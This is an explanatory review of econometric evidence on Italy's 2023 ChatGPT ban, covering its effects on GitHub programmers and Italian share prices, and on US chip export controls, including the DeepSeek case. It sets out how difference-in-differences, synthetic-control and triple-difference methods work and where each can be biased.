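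The ban's suddenness helped researchers. Bertomeu and colleagues found no press article that had warned of it, so programmers could not have rushed to finish work beforehand and investors could not have sold their shares early. The Garante also acted on privacy grounds, which were unrelated to how well Italian programmers or companies were doing. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually take up a new tool gradually, and that early adopters may be more skilled or more motivated than the rest. Comparing users with non-users then mixes the effect of the tool with those differences. The ban largely avoided this problem because everyone in Italy lost access at once.

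### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that Italian programmers made an average of 10 contributions a day before the block and 6 after it. The fall of 4 need not all be due to the ban, since Easter was approaching and people may have been winding down. If output in other countries fell from 10 to 9 over the same days, a difference-in-differences estimate subtracts that change:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

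effect = (6 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −4 − (−1) = −3

The other countries supply the missing counterfactual. They suggest that Italian output would have been 9 without the ban, and it was 6.

This works only if Italian output would otherwise have changed by the same amount as output elsewhere, an assumption called parallel trends. The two groups can have different levels of output, so a fall from 20 to 19 in the other countries would give the same answer. But if Italian output would have fallen by 2 without the ban, perhaps because holidays started sooner in Italy, the true effect is −2. Researchers can't check the assumption directly, so they check whether the two groups moved together before the ban, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

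The method also assumes that the ban did not affect the comparison group through spillover. French programmers who work with Italians might have got less done because their partners had slowed down. If this caused half of the fall elsewhere, the ordinary seasonal fall was only 0.5 and the true effect was −3.5. If French programmers instead picked up work that Italians had dropped, output elsewhere would have fallen further without the ban, and −3 overstates the effect.

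With thousands of people and many days, researchers obtain the estimate from a regression:

Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + β × D(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here Y(i,t) is the output of person i on day t, α(i) is that person's usual level, and λ(t) is the effect of anything that affected everyone that day. D(i,t) equals 1 for Italians during the ban and 0 otherwise, and ε(i,t) is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

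Synthetic control is a related method for cases in which no single country is a good match. The researcher builds an artificial Italy from a weighted average of other countries, choosing weights that make the average follow the real Italy closely before the ban. For example, if Spain had an output of 12 and Austria 7, a mixture of 60% Spain and 40% Austria would match Italy's 10. If Spain then fell to 11 and Austria to 6, the artificial Italy would fall to 9, and the estimated effect would be the gap between 9 and Italy's actual 6. A real application would fit the weights over many earlier dates, because almost any two countries can be weighted to match Italy on a single date.

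### What happened to programmers

Three of the studies use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Its public records show who did what and when, so researchers can follow thousands of people day by day. The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared while the ban was still in force. The two economists later replaced it with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

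| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period compared | Main result for Italian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | 8,193 | Austria, France | 2 working days before, 2 after | Chance of releasing software down about 50% among users with a listed organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before, 4 after | No clear overall change; less experienced users up 8–9% |
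| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Productivity down 6.4%; novices down 15.2% |

The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On an average day, only 2.4% of the affiliated users published one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, or a fall of between 9% and 91%. They found no significant change in three broader measures of activity, or in any of the four measures for users without a listed organisation. If the ban had done nothing, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. Activities for which ChatGPT is useless, such as adding a member to a project, did not change, which supports the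 finding.

Over the next three working days, the estimated fall was small and no longer statistically significant, and Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that output had recovered. The confidence interval for those days includes a fall of about 45%, so the recovery is uncertain too.

They suspected that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban. The simplest way is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Using a form of synthetic control on data from 25 EU countries, they estimated that Google searches about VPNs in Italy jumped by 52 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, on the first working day of the ban and stayed about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 10% through hard-to-detect connections known as bridges but hardly at all through ordinary ones. The search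 data don't show how many people went on to use a VPN, and neither series covers programmers alone, but the timing fits their explanation.

In the second version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped releases as a separate main outcome and measured whether a user had done any productive work on GitHub on a given day. They found no significant change in this measure among Italian users as a whole. However, the chance that a user resolved any issues (reported bugs and requests), a fairly routine task, on a given day fell by about a third from a low base. This drop was concentrated among experienced users, though the estimate for that group alone is significant only at the 10% level.

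The ban appeared to help users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later. They were 8–9% more likely to produce something on a given day, depending on how output was defined, and their score for getting proposed edits accepted rose by nearly half. The gain in output is borderline statistically significant. The evidence for the gain in accepted edits is much stronger and survived a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The accepted edits also contained more lines of code, which Kreitmeir and Raschky concede could mean less efficient code. They explain the gains by arguing that beginners lost more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they saved with its help. They cite research in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

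To check that Easter was not responsible, they repeated the analysis for the week before Good Friday in 2022, when there was no ban, and found no similar pattern. They also removed the comparison countries one at a time, and the results held.

Bonabi and colleagues thought a few days was too short to judge software development, which moves through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. They added up each user's new projects, code changes and proposed edits by week, and matched Italian users with similar ones in France and Portugal. Productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 10%. Novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, had the largest fall, 15.2%. The middle half had an estimated fall of 5%, which was not significant, and the most experienced quarter showed no change.

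Bonabi and colleagues found no significant differences between Italy and the comparison countries in the weeks before the ban, which they take as support for parallel trends. But relative to the last week before the ban, Italian productivity was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks before it, and about level in the final month. An effect this small is sensitive to which weeks are used as the baseline. A rough calculation from their weekly figures shows that comparing the ban with only the final four weeks would reduce the estimated loss from 6% to about 4%.

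They also report that Italians reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more in the month after the ban ended than before it began, and they attribute the increase to ChatGPT. This explanation is harder to accept because Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban. Regaining access should at most have returned them to the earlier level, and losing it had caused no measurable fall. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's return freed up time for collaboration, but something else that changed in Italy in May could equally explain the increase.

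### What happened in financial markets

Share prices are useful because they respond to news within hours and reflect what investors expect. Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 companies of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and the UK. They classed a company as highly exposed to ChatGPT if the software could do many of the workers' tasks in its industry, as in information or professional services. They then compared the difference in share price movements between highly exposed and other companies in Italy with the same difference abroad.

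The result of 8.7 percentage points over the four weeks combines two gaps. Exposed companies elsewhere in Europe did 4.7 points better than others, and the estimates imply that exposed companies in Italy did about 4 points worse than others. The result therefore doesn't mean that exposed Italian shares fell by 8.7%. More than half of it depends on the assumption that Italian technology companies would otherwise have shared in the gains their counterparts made abroad. Young and small companies also did worse than old and large ones, by about 7 points. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

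The result is puzzlingly large. A company's share price reflects its expected profits over many years. If a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for a month would take only about 0.4% off its value. Investors must have feared much longer restrictions, or something else was depressing these shares. Prices did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues read this as lasting damage to confidence, but we would also expect no recovery if the ban had not caused the decline. They did rule out one alternative, that exposed Italian companies react more strongly to bad news about the country. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022, these companies did no worse than others.

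The French, Spanish and German authorities announced their own investigations of ChatGPT in April. If investors expected bans there too, shares in the comparison group would also have fallen, hiding part of the effect of Italy's ban. To check for this spillover, Bertomeu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only British companies and found much the same result for returns.

They also studied the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts. It tends to widen when some traders know more than others. During the ban, spreads on Italian shares widened by about one and a half standard deviations, but by less for companies with more foreign investors, who could still use ChatGPT. This fits the idea that the ban made it harder for local investors to process information.

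Outside events are less likely to distort their comparison of analysts. Analysts based in Italy were about 11% less likely to issue a profit forecast in a given month than foreign analysts who covered the same company. Bad news about that company would have reached both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also tests whether analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, which the GitHub studies don't do. Software that detects AI-written text indicated that they did. Forecasts also became less accurate. The abstract of that version reports the results on analysts and spreads but not the 8.7% figure.

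### Why one ban produced different answers

The results conflict most sharply for inexperienced programmers, whose output rose by 8–9% according to Kreitmeir and Raschky and fell by 15% according to Bonabi and colleagues. This may be partly because they measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user was active on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much a user did in a week. A beginner who makes one small change on each of three days instead of ten changes in one afternoon is more active by the daily measure but less productive by the weekly one. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted actions and got results broadly similar to their daily ones, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

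The two teams also defined "inexperienced" differently. One used the newer half of all accounts, and the other used only the newest quarter. Perhaps ChatGPT was indispensable to complete beginners but hindered people with a few years' practice. Neither team tested this, which would require analyzing both groups in the same data.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the time window. A longer window can pick up effects that take weeks to appear, but it does not resolve the disagreement, because the studies already differ in the first week. For that week, Bonabi and colleagues estimate a 7.9% fall among all Italian users, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimates for nearly the same days are compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. The intervals overlap only for falls of about 1% to 4%. If the two measures are at all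 comparable, a small early loss is easiest to reconcile with both.

Circumvention makes all of the estimates harder to interpret. If half of the Italians who relied on ChatGPT kept using it through a VPN without losing any time, the effect on those who lost access would be about twice the average for the whole group. The larger number is the right one for estimating what ChatGPT is worth to a programmer, but an evaluation of the ban needs the average, because the ban's effect depends partly on how many people get around it.

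Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference, because their results were similar when they looked only at the first week, before many people would have installed one. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that many people installed one within that week. Large companies often forbid VPNs on their networks, so employees of listed firms may have had less opportunity to evade the block than people programming at home.

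Users could also switch to other tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues date Claude's European launch to May 2024 and Bard's to July 2023, both after the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues also give July for Bard. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found that projects written in languages Copilot supported fell by 5.2%, while those in unsupported languages fell by 8.5%. Switching to Copilot would produce a smaller fall in supported languages, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

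A more basic problem, which larger samples would not fix, is that the studies follow tens of thousands of programmers but only one country that had a ban. A national event in Italy that April, such as an unusual pattern of holidays or a large employer's deadline, would affect many Italian users together, and its effect would appear in the regression as an effect of the ban. The usual standard errors assume that users are independent, so they understate this uncertainty. A stricter test is to pretend that each of the other countries had imposed the ban and see how often a change as large as Italy's appears. If Italy's change is the largest of 25 countries, chance alone would produce that result one time in 25, compared with one time in three if the only countries are Italy, France and Portugal.

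### The ban as policy

Both teams of economists drew lessons for regulators. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that bans like Italy's are easy to evade and disrupt work, and that policymakers should weigh the economic cost before imposing them. Bertomeu said in a press release from Washington University in St. Louis that the Garante had acted without consulting anyone affected and that the data "demonstrate what can go wrong" when regulators skip a cost-benefit analysis.

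The advice to consider costs is sensible, but evaluating the ban also requires evidence of its benefits. The Garante wanted to stop unlawful use of personal data and to protect children. To judge whether it succeeded, an evaluator would need to know how many children under 13 stopped using ChatGPT, how many people objected to the use of their data, and whether OpenAI then left those data out of training. None of the studies measured these things. Their findings also differ on whether the ban caused a net loss of output, since the second version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study found a gain for about half of the programmers.

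The loss of output was also modest if the estimates are right. A 6.4% drop for four weeks is about 0.5% of a year's output, and it applies to open-source programmers, who were probably among the heaviest users of ChatGPT. Whether the ban was worth that loss depends on how much it protected privacy.

The events of the case are more relevant to the Garante's aim. The Garante set a deadline and threatened a fine, OpenAI offered remedies within a week, and access returned only after the company had added an age check and a right to object. These changes addressed concerns about children and data use that fixing the March fault had not. OpenAI might have made them eventually, especially with other European authorities opening investigations, but the sequence is strong evidence that the order at least made them happen sooner. It does not show that the changes reduced harm. An age check protects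 few children if they can easily give a false birth date, and a right to object protects only people who learn of it and use it.

A difference-in-differences study could easily have missed even a large privacy benefit. According to a press release of 28 April that Bertomeu and colleagues cite, the changes gave more rights to European users and non-users, so people in France probably gained some of the same protections as people in Italy. Comparing Europe with Japan can miss the effects of the AI Act for the same reason. The block itself also had a direct effect only in Italy, because OpenAI received no new conversations from Italian addresses for four weeks, although people who used a VPN gave up that protection.

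### What a 2023 ban can say about current rules

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, and programmers mostly used it by copying questions and answers in and out of a chat window. Later systems make fewer elementary mistakes and can carry out long tasks by themselves. The proposed reason beginners did better without ChatGPT was the poor quality of its answers, so the finding is very weak evidence about beginners now. We also can't tell from the Italian data whether a block today would do more harm, because people have built more of their work around these systems, or less, because they have more alternatives.

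The ban was also short, and most people expected access to return, so a programmer could put off a difficult task for a few weeks and a company had no reason to retrain its staff or buy another product. A permanent ban would remove the option of waiting but give people time to adapt, so multiplying a four-week loss by 13 would not give a reliable estimate of the loss over a year.

The closest current equivalent to the ban is an order under the AI Act to withdraw a model from the market. Judging from the Italian case, users will probably look for ways around such an order within a day or so, and a company facing the loss of a national market may change its product within weeks. The case is much less informative about compute thresholds, reporting duties or chip controls, which apply to companies and don't restrict public access.

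If a regulator decides in advance what to measure, it could learn more from a service's withdrawal than the Garante did. Italy's ban produced detailed evidence on programming because GitHub happened to record programmers' activity. If the Garante had required OpenAI to count under-age accounts and objections before and after the changes, in Italy and elsewhere, researchers could have studied privacy as carefully.

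## Statistical studies of chip export controls

The United States has restricted enough products and named enough Chinese firms for economists to study export controls statistically. Five recent studies compare firms or products covered by the controls with similar ones that are not. Together they find less trade in the restricted goods, losses for companies in both countries, and mixed evidence on Chinese innovation. Only one examines the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 directly, and none measures what Chinese AI developers can do.

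### Why export controls leave better records

Customs authorities classify legal shipments by international six-digit product codes, so researchers can compare monthly trade in the same goods across many countries. BIS, the US agency that runs the controls, also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign firms and institutions that need a US licence to receive American goods. BIS usually reviews licence applications with a presumption that it will refuse them. Each entry on the list is dated, and researchers can match the names to company accounts, share prices and patents.

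The controls also provide more comparison groups than the EU's AI Act does, because BIS restricts only some firms in an industry and only some of a group of similar products. The samples are larger too, with more than 1,000 Chinese entries on the Entity List.

Product codes in trade data are much broader than the legal controls. One six-digit code covers processors of every kind, from the controller in a washing machine to an AI chip. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, avoids this problem by using export records that include each product's legal classification. These records show that the controlled share of US exports doubled between 2010 and 2024. But the paper's natural experiment is the 2014 restriction on exports to Russia, so the paper provides no estimate for China.

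### Listed firms and their American suppliers

When BIS lists a Chinese firm, its American suppliers lose a customer. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, estimates how much share value 156 such suppliers lost after announcements between 2010 and 2022. It uses share prices from well before each announcement to estimate how a supplier's shares normally moved with the market, then measures the departure from that pattern. In the 20 days after an announcement, the shares lost about 2.5% more than expected, mostly in the first few days.

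A 2.5% fall in share price is a loss of $857 million for the average supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156. Crosignani and colleagues kept this total in a 2025 revision, *Securing Technological Leadership?*. The figures imply that the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so very large companies probably account for much of the loss. If those companies' shares fell by less than 2.5%, the total is too high.

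Crosignani and colleagues also compared suppliers' accounts with those of US firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to listed customers. Over the three years after a listing, suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their employment by 7.1%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its average level. Investment showed no robust change. Confidential loan records showed that banks lent the suppliers less, at higher interest rates and for shorter periods.

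These comparisons exclude 16 of 145 cases in which a supplier's shares did not fall most at its customer's first listing. Selecting cases by how badly investors reacted could exaggerate the harm, although the reported results are similar, if noisier, when all the cases are included. Suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps fearing that these firms would resell the goods, and did not make up the loss with customers elsewhere.

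The Chinese firms on the list shrank much more. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared 149 of them with about 2,100 similar unlisted firms, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, averaged over the following five years. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. They found no significant change in solvency and concluded that listed firms get smaller but mostly stay in business.

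That conclusion is weak because the sample leaves out firms that closed soon after they were listed. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data, including the required three or more years of accounts after listing. That requirement also excludes the 491 Chinese firms that BIS added in 2023 and 2024. The average listed firm in the sample had about 640 employees before it was listed, so the estimates may not apply to much larger firms such as Huawei.

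Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, examined whether listed firms responded by doing more research. They used data on publicly traded Chinese manufacturing and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022. They matched each company listed since 2018 with an unlisted one that had been about equally likely to be listed, judging by its productivity, subsidies and other characteristics. They found no significant change in research and development (R&D) spending in the year of listing or the year after. Government subsidies rose by about 23%. Total assets fell by about 6%, though this result was not significant under a second method.

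Several earlier studies reported that listing stimulated innovation, and based this partly on a rise in R&D as a share of assets. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that the share rose because assets fell. If a firm with assets of 100 spends 6 on R&D, a fall in assets to 94 raises the share from 6% to 6.4% with no extra research.

### Controlled products

An older rule offers a better comparison group. In 2006, BIS drafted restrictions on selling China certain civilian goods with military uses, covering 77 product codes. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 and controlled the other 59 from June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

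Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other suppliers replaced only part of the loss. R&D spending rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%, while sales fell by 3.4%. The firms patented more in unrelated fields as well as in controlled technologies, so they did more than copy the goods they could no longer buy.

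BIS considered military usefulness, the volume of US exports and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere when it chose the 18 products. The products it kept may therefore have been ones that Chinese firms had more reason to develop anyway. The two groups' innovation had not diverged before 2007, which is reassuring. When Liu and colleagues matched firms on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained but the increase in R&D was no longer significant.

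The study also reports that patents related to controlled goods rose by 361% among the affected firms' domestic suppliers, from a base of only about 0.02 patent applications per firm per year. The researchers had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. A company that won customers by inventing a substitute after 2007 would count as having been a supplier all along, which would exaggerate the effect.

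*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the study closest to current policy. It tracks monthly exports of 32 products, including chips and the machines for making them, from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies. The data run from January 2017 to August 2024 and cover four rounds of US controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

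The study used a triple difference, which adds a second comparison to the difference-in-differences method. Suppose exports of controlled chips to China fall by 30 and those to other countries fall by 5, a gap of 25. If exports of uncontrolled products to China fall by 10 and those to other countries fall by 5, the second gap is 5. Subtracting it from the first removes the effect of any general weakening of trade with China and gives an estimated effect of the controls of 25 − 5 = 20.

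By this method, the controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21.6%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 39% to no change. US exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, but equipment exports from the other economies rose by 66.2%, with an interval from 38% to 100%. Equipment exports to China rose by 139% from the EU, 94% from Singapore and 65% from Japan, but fell by 38% from Taiwan. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups, the 66.2% increase shrank to about 37% but remained significant.

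### Comparing the results

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Period | Main estimates | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | US suppliers of listed Chinese firms | Expected share prices; similar US exporters to China | 2010–2022 (shares), 2007–2022 (accounts) | $130 billion of market value lost; revenue −8.6%; jobs −7.1%; less bank lending | What does listing cost American suppliers? |
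| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed Chinese firms | Similar unlisted firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%; assets −36%; jobs −33% | How much do surviving listed firms shrink? |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded Chinese firms listed in 2018–2022 | Matched unlisted firms | 2015–2022 | R&D unchanged; assets −6%; subsidies +23% | Do listed firms soon spend more on research? |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese importers of 59 controlled products | Importers of 18 dropped products | 2000–2013 | R&D +49%; patents +41%; sales −3% | Do firms innovate more when they lose certain imports? |
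| Bonnet and colleagues | Controlled chips and equipment sold to China | Same products sold elsewhere; uncontrolled products | 2017–2024 | US chips −22%; other economies' equipment +66% | How do controls change legal trade? |

The two restrictions differ in scope, which may explain why listed firms suffered severe losses while innovation rose after 2007. The 2007 rule deprived importers of particular products but barely affected their sales, so they could still afford research. A listed firm needs a licence for nearly everything it buys from the United States, and it may lose more than half its revenue. The studies also cover different time spans. Liu and colleagues found that the innovation response grew over several years, whereas Hayakawa and Yang could follow firms for only one year after the year of listing.

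Harm to one firm can lead another to innovate. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The new suppliers may have been worse or more expensive, which would hurt the listed firms, but the orders gave the suppliers money and a reason to improve. A study of listed firms alone would miss those gains.

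The two studies of listed firms' accounts are harder to reconcile. Albertson and colleagues found a 35% fall in revenue in the first year, but Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in income. Listed firms may find it easier to raise money and obtain subsidies, and the two teams chose their comparison firms differently. Someone would have to apply both methods to the same firms to find out which difference matters.

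Other countries failed to replace most of the American goods lost in 2007, but they sold China far more equipment after 2022. By then China was building chip factories with heavy state support, and its buyers expected European and Japanese restrictions to follow.

### What could distort the estimates

BIS often lists firms because they are advancing in technologies that worry it. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be listed. If such companies would have outgrown their rivals anyway, simply comparing them with unlisted firms understates the damage from listing and overstates any boost to innovation. Huawei's R&D spending, for example, rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before its listing, to 161.5 billion in 2022. But its growth slowed from about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018 to about 12% a year afterwards,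 so the increase alone doesn't show that sanctions led Huawei to spend more on R&D.

Matching reduces this bias only for characteristics that researchers can observe. BIS may know from intelligence reports about a military contract or a coming breakthrough that doesn't appear in company accounts. The bias can also go the other way if a firm faces criminal charges when BIS lists it. The firm may lose customers because of the charges, and the comparison would then overstate the listing's effect.

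Buyers may stockpile before a rule takes effect. Suppose a factory uses 10 imported components a month. Expecting a ban, it buys 15 a month for half a year and then 5 a month for the next half-year. Its recorded imports fall by 67% after the rule, although it always had the 10 components it needed each month. Hayakawa and Yang found signs of stockpiling among firms whose licence applications BIS reviews case by case. These firms increased their inventories, probably because they could still import but feared that they soon could not.

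Stockpiling may also explain part of the 66% increase in equipment sales to China. Chinese firms reportedly hurried to buy before the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls in 2023. If firms were buying early, sales should later fall below their normal level. Bonnet and colleagues found that the increase became large after about eight months and lasted, so stockpiling alone is an unlikely explanation. But their data end in August 2024, perhaps too early to show a later fall.

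Rerouting chips through other countries can make an ineffective control look effective. Suppose US firms sell 100 units of a chip to China and 100 to other countries. After a control, sales to China fall to 90 and sales elsewhere rise to 110. Comparing the two gives a relative fall of 18% (90/110 − 1), although direct sales to China fell by only 10%. If buyers elsewhere then ship the extra 10 units to China, Chinese buyers still receive 100 units, but the estimate remains 18%. Bonnet and colleagues checked for rerouting through Southeast Asia and report that their main results held. Customs records cannot identify chips that smugglers hide or mislabel, or show the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

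How a study should treat Chinese subsidies depends on why they rose. If Beijing gave a firm money because the United States had listed it, the subsidy is part of the effect of listing, and a study that removed it would no longer measure the full effect. If Beijing would have given the money anyway, the subsidy is a separate cause that the study must remove. Both probably happened. Subsidies to listed firms rose more than those to matched companies, which suggests that Beijing was responding to the listings. But China's national chip fund, which had already invested about $20 billion, began a second phase of about $28 billion in 2019, before any of the four rounds of controls. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that new factories planned years earlier probably contributed to a sharp rise in China's share of world chip production in 2023.

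Spillover, which complicated the Italian studies, can also inflate these estimates. Suppose a listed firm's sales fall from 100 to 70 and an unlisted rival picks up the lost orders, raising the rival's sales from 100 to 130. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −60, twice the listed firm's loss, even though the two firms' combined sales have not changed. The bias will be small if thousands of firms share the orders, but large if they go to one or two close rivals, which researchers would most like to use for comparison. Albertson and colleagues do not estimate spillover, so the 58% fall they report is not an estimate of the loss to Chinese industry as a whole.

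### From trade and profits to AI capability

The 2022 chip controls were meant to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the technology for making them, not simply to reduce trade or profits, according to *Collateral Damage*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank.

A 21.6% fall in the value of chip exports cannot show how far that aim succeeded. Exports would fall by 20% if advanced chips made up a fifth of their value and sales of those chips stopped completely, or if sales of all chips fell by a fifth. Chinese AI developers would be in very different positions in the two cases. Value is also a poor measure of computing power. If Nvidia replaced a banned chip with a permitted one that ran half as fast but cost the same, the export figures would not change even though buyers got half the computing power.

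US export figures may not include many of the relevant chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and any shipped directly from Taiwan to China would normally count as Taiwanese exports. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by about 26% after the controls. That figure may better reflect what happened to AI chips, but it also mixes advanced and ordinary products.

The other four studies are further from the policy's aim. Liu and colleagues examined a rule that predates modern AI chips, and a patent count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough, so a Chinese firm could double its patents and still be years from making an advanced chip. The three Entity List studies cover controls imposed on named firms for many reasons, including sanctions violations and military ties. Albertson and colleagues caution that their results do not address innovation or the product-based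 controls that the United States has mainly used to restrict China's access to AI technology.

American suppliers' losses are a cost of the policy, but they don't show whether it had a benefit. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a critic of the New York Fed research accepts that controls reduce US companies' sales but argues that their competitive position relative to foreign rivals matters more. On that view, giving up a sale to Huawei is worthwhile if it keeps Chinese firms from reaching the technological frontier. The main danger is that companies in other countries will make the sale instead. The 66% rise in equipment exports from other economies suggests this danger is real, although many of the machines may have gone to factories that make ordinary chips.

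All the data end in 2024 or earlier, before the United States began reviewing H200 sales case by case and restricted remote access to chips. To test whether the controls achieve their aim, a study would have to measure how much computing power Chinese developers have, and how far their best models trail the American ones, with and without the controls. Too few companies train such models to provide a large sample, which is one reason the debate has so often focused on one Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

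## What a single case can prove about chip export controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 performed about as well as leading American models, and the company said it cost $5.6 million to train. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT on Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Some commentators took the models as proof that American chip controls had failed, and others as proof that Washington should tighten them.

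Statistical studies of trade and company accounts can't settle this, but the history of one developer can at least show how the controls affected that developer. Political scientists call this kind of inference from a case "process tracing."

### Four readings of DeepSeek

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, argues that the controls may be speeding up China's AI progress. American developers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, whereas DeepSeek's engineers had to find ways to train a strong model on limited hardware. Once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have the efficient methods as well. The argument assumes that Chinese developers would have become efficient more slowly without the controls. It also depends on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, as Brookings acknowledges.

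RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, so a cheaper model was to be expected whether or not chips were scarce. RAND attributes DeepSeek's success partly to gaps in the rules, including a year in which Nvidia could legally sell China a chip nearly as good as the banned one. If the United States had closed that gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use Nvidia's H20, whose computing performance was 6.7 times worse than the H100's. RAND assumes that Chinese developers with more chips would have run more experiments and made faster progress. It adds that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field.

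CSIS agrees that flaws in the October 2022 rules explain much of DeepSeek's success, but thinks the controls still hold China back. It calls it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead without them. Before the controls, leading Chinese firms were producing more AI patents than American firms and nearly as many highly cited papers, and were spending nearly as much on data centres. CSIS also argues that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so those it could not sell to China went mostly to American companies. If so, the controls could have widened the American lead even without slowing any Chinese developer.

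In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), chip industry historian Chris Miller considers the controls' effects on Chinese models separately from their effects on chipmaking. He concludes that the controls have not seriously slowed improvements in the models, since these scored about as well as American ones on benchmarks. His conclusion implies that Chinese models would not have been much better without the controls, but a benchmark comparison can't show that.

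In 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, from buying an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced kind of chipmaking equipment. Miller argues that with such machines, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. The US commerce secretary expected the Chinese company Huawei to produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

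Some of these conclusions are compatible. The October 2022 rules may have failed to keep good chips from DeepSeek, and stricter rules might still have succeeded. The main disagreement is about how far China would have got without any controls, which DeepSeek's benchmark scores don't measure.

### DeepSeek's chips and costs

The four accounts share most of the basic facts. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI for trading and had bought thousands of chips before the controls began.

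| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | High-Flyer has more than 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best AI chip |
| October 2022 | The United States bars sales to China of the A100 and its successor, the H100 |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia lawfully sells China modified versions, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | The United States bars those too |
| Early 2024 | Smugglers are moving H100s into China on a large scale, according to CSIS's industry sources |
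| December 2024 | DeepSeek reports training V3 on 2,048 H800s |

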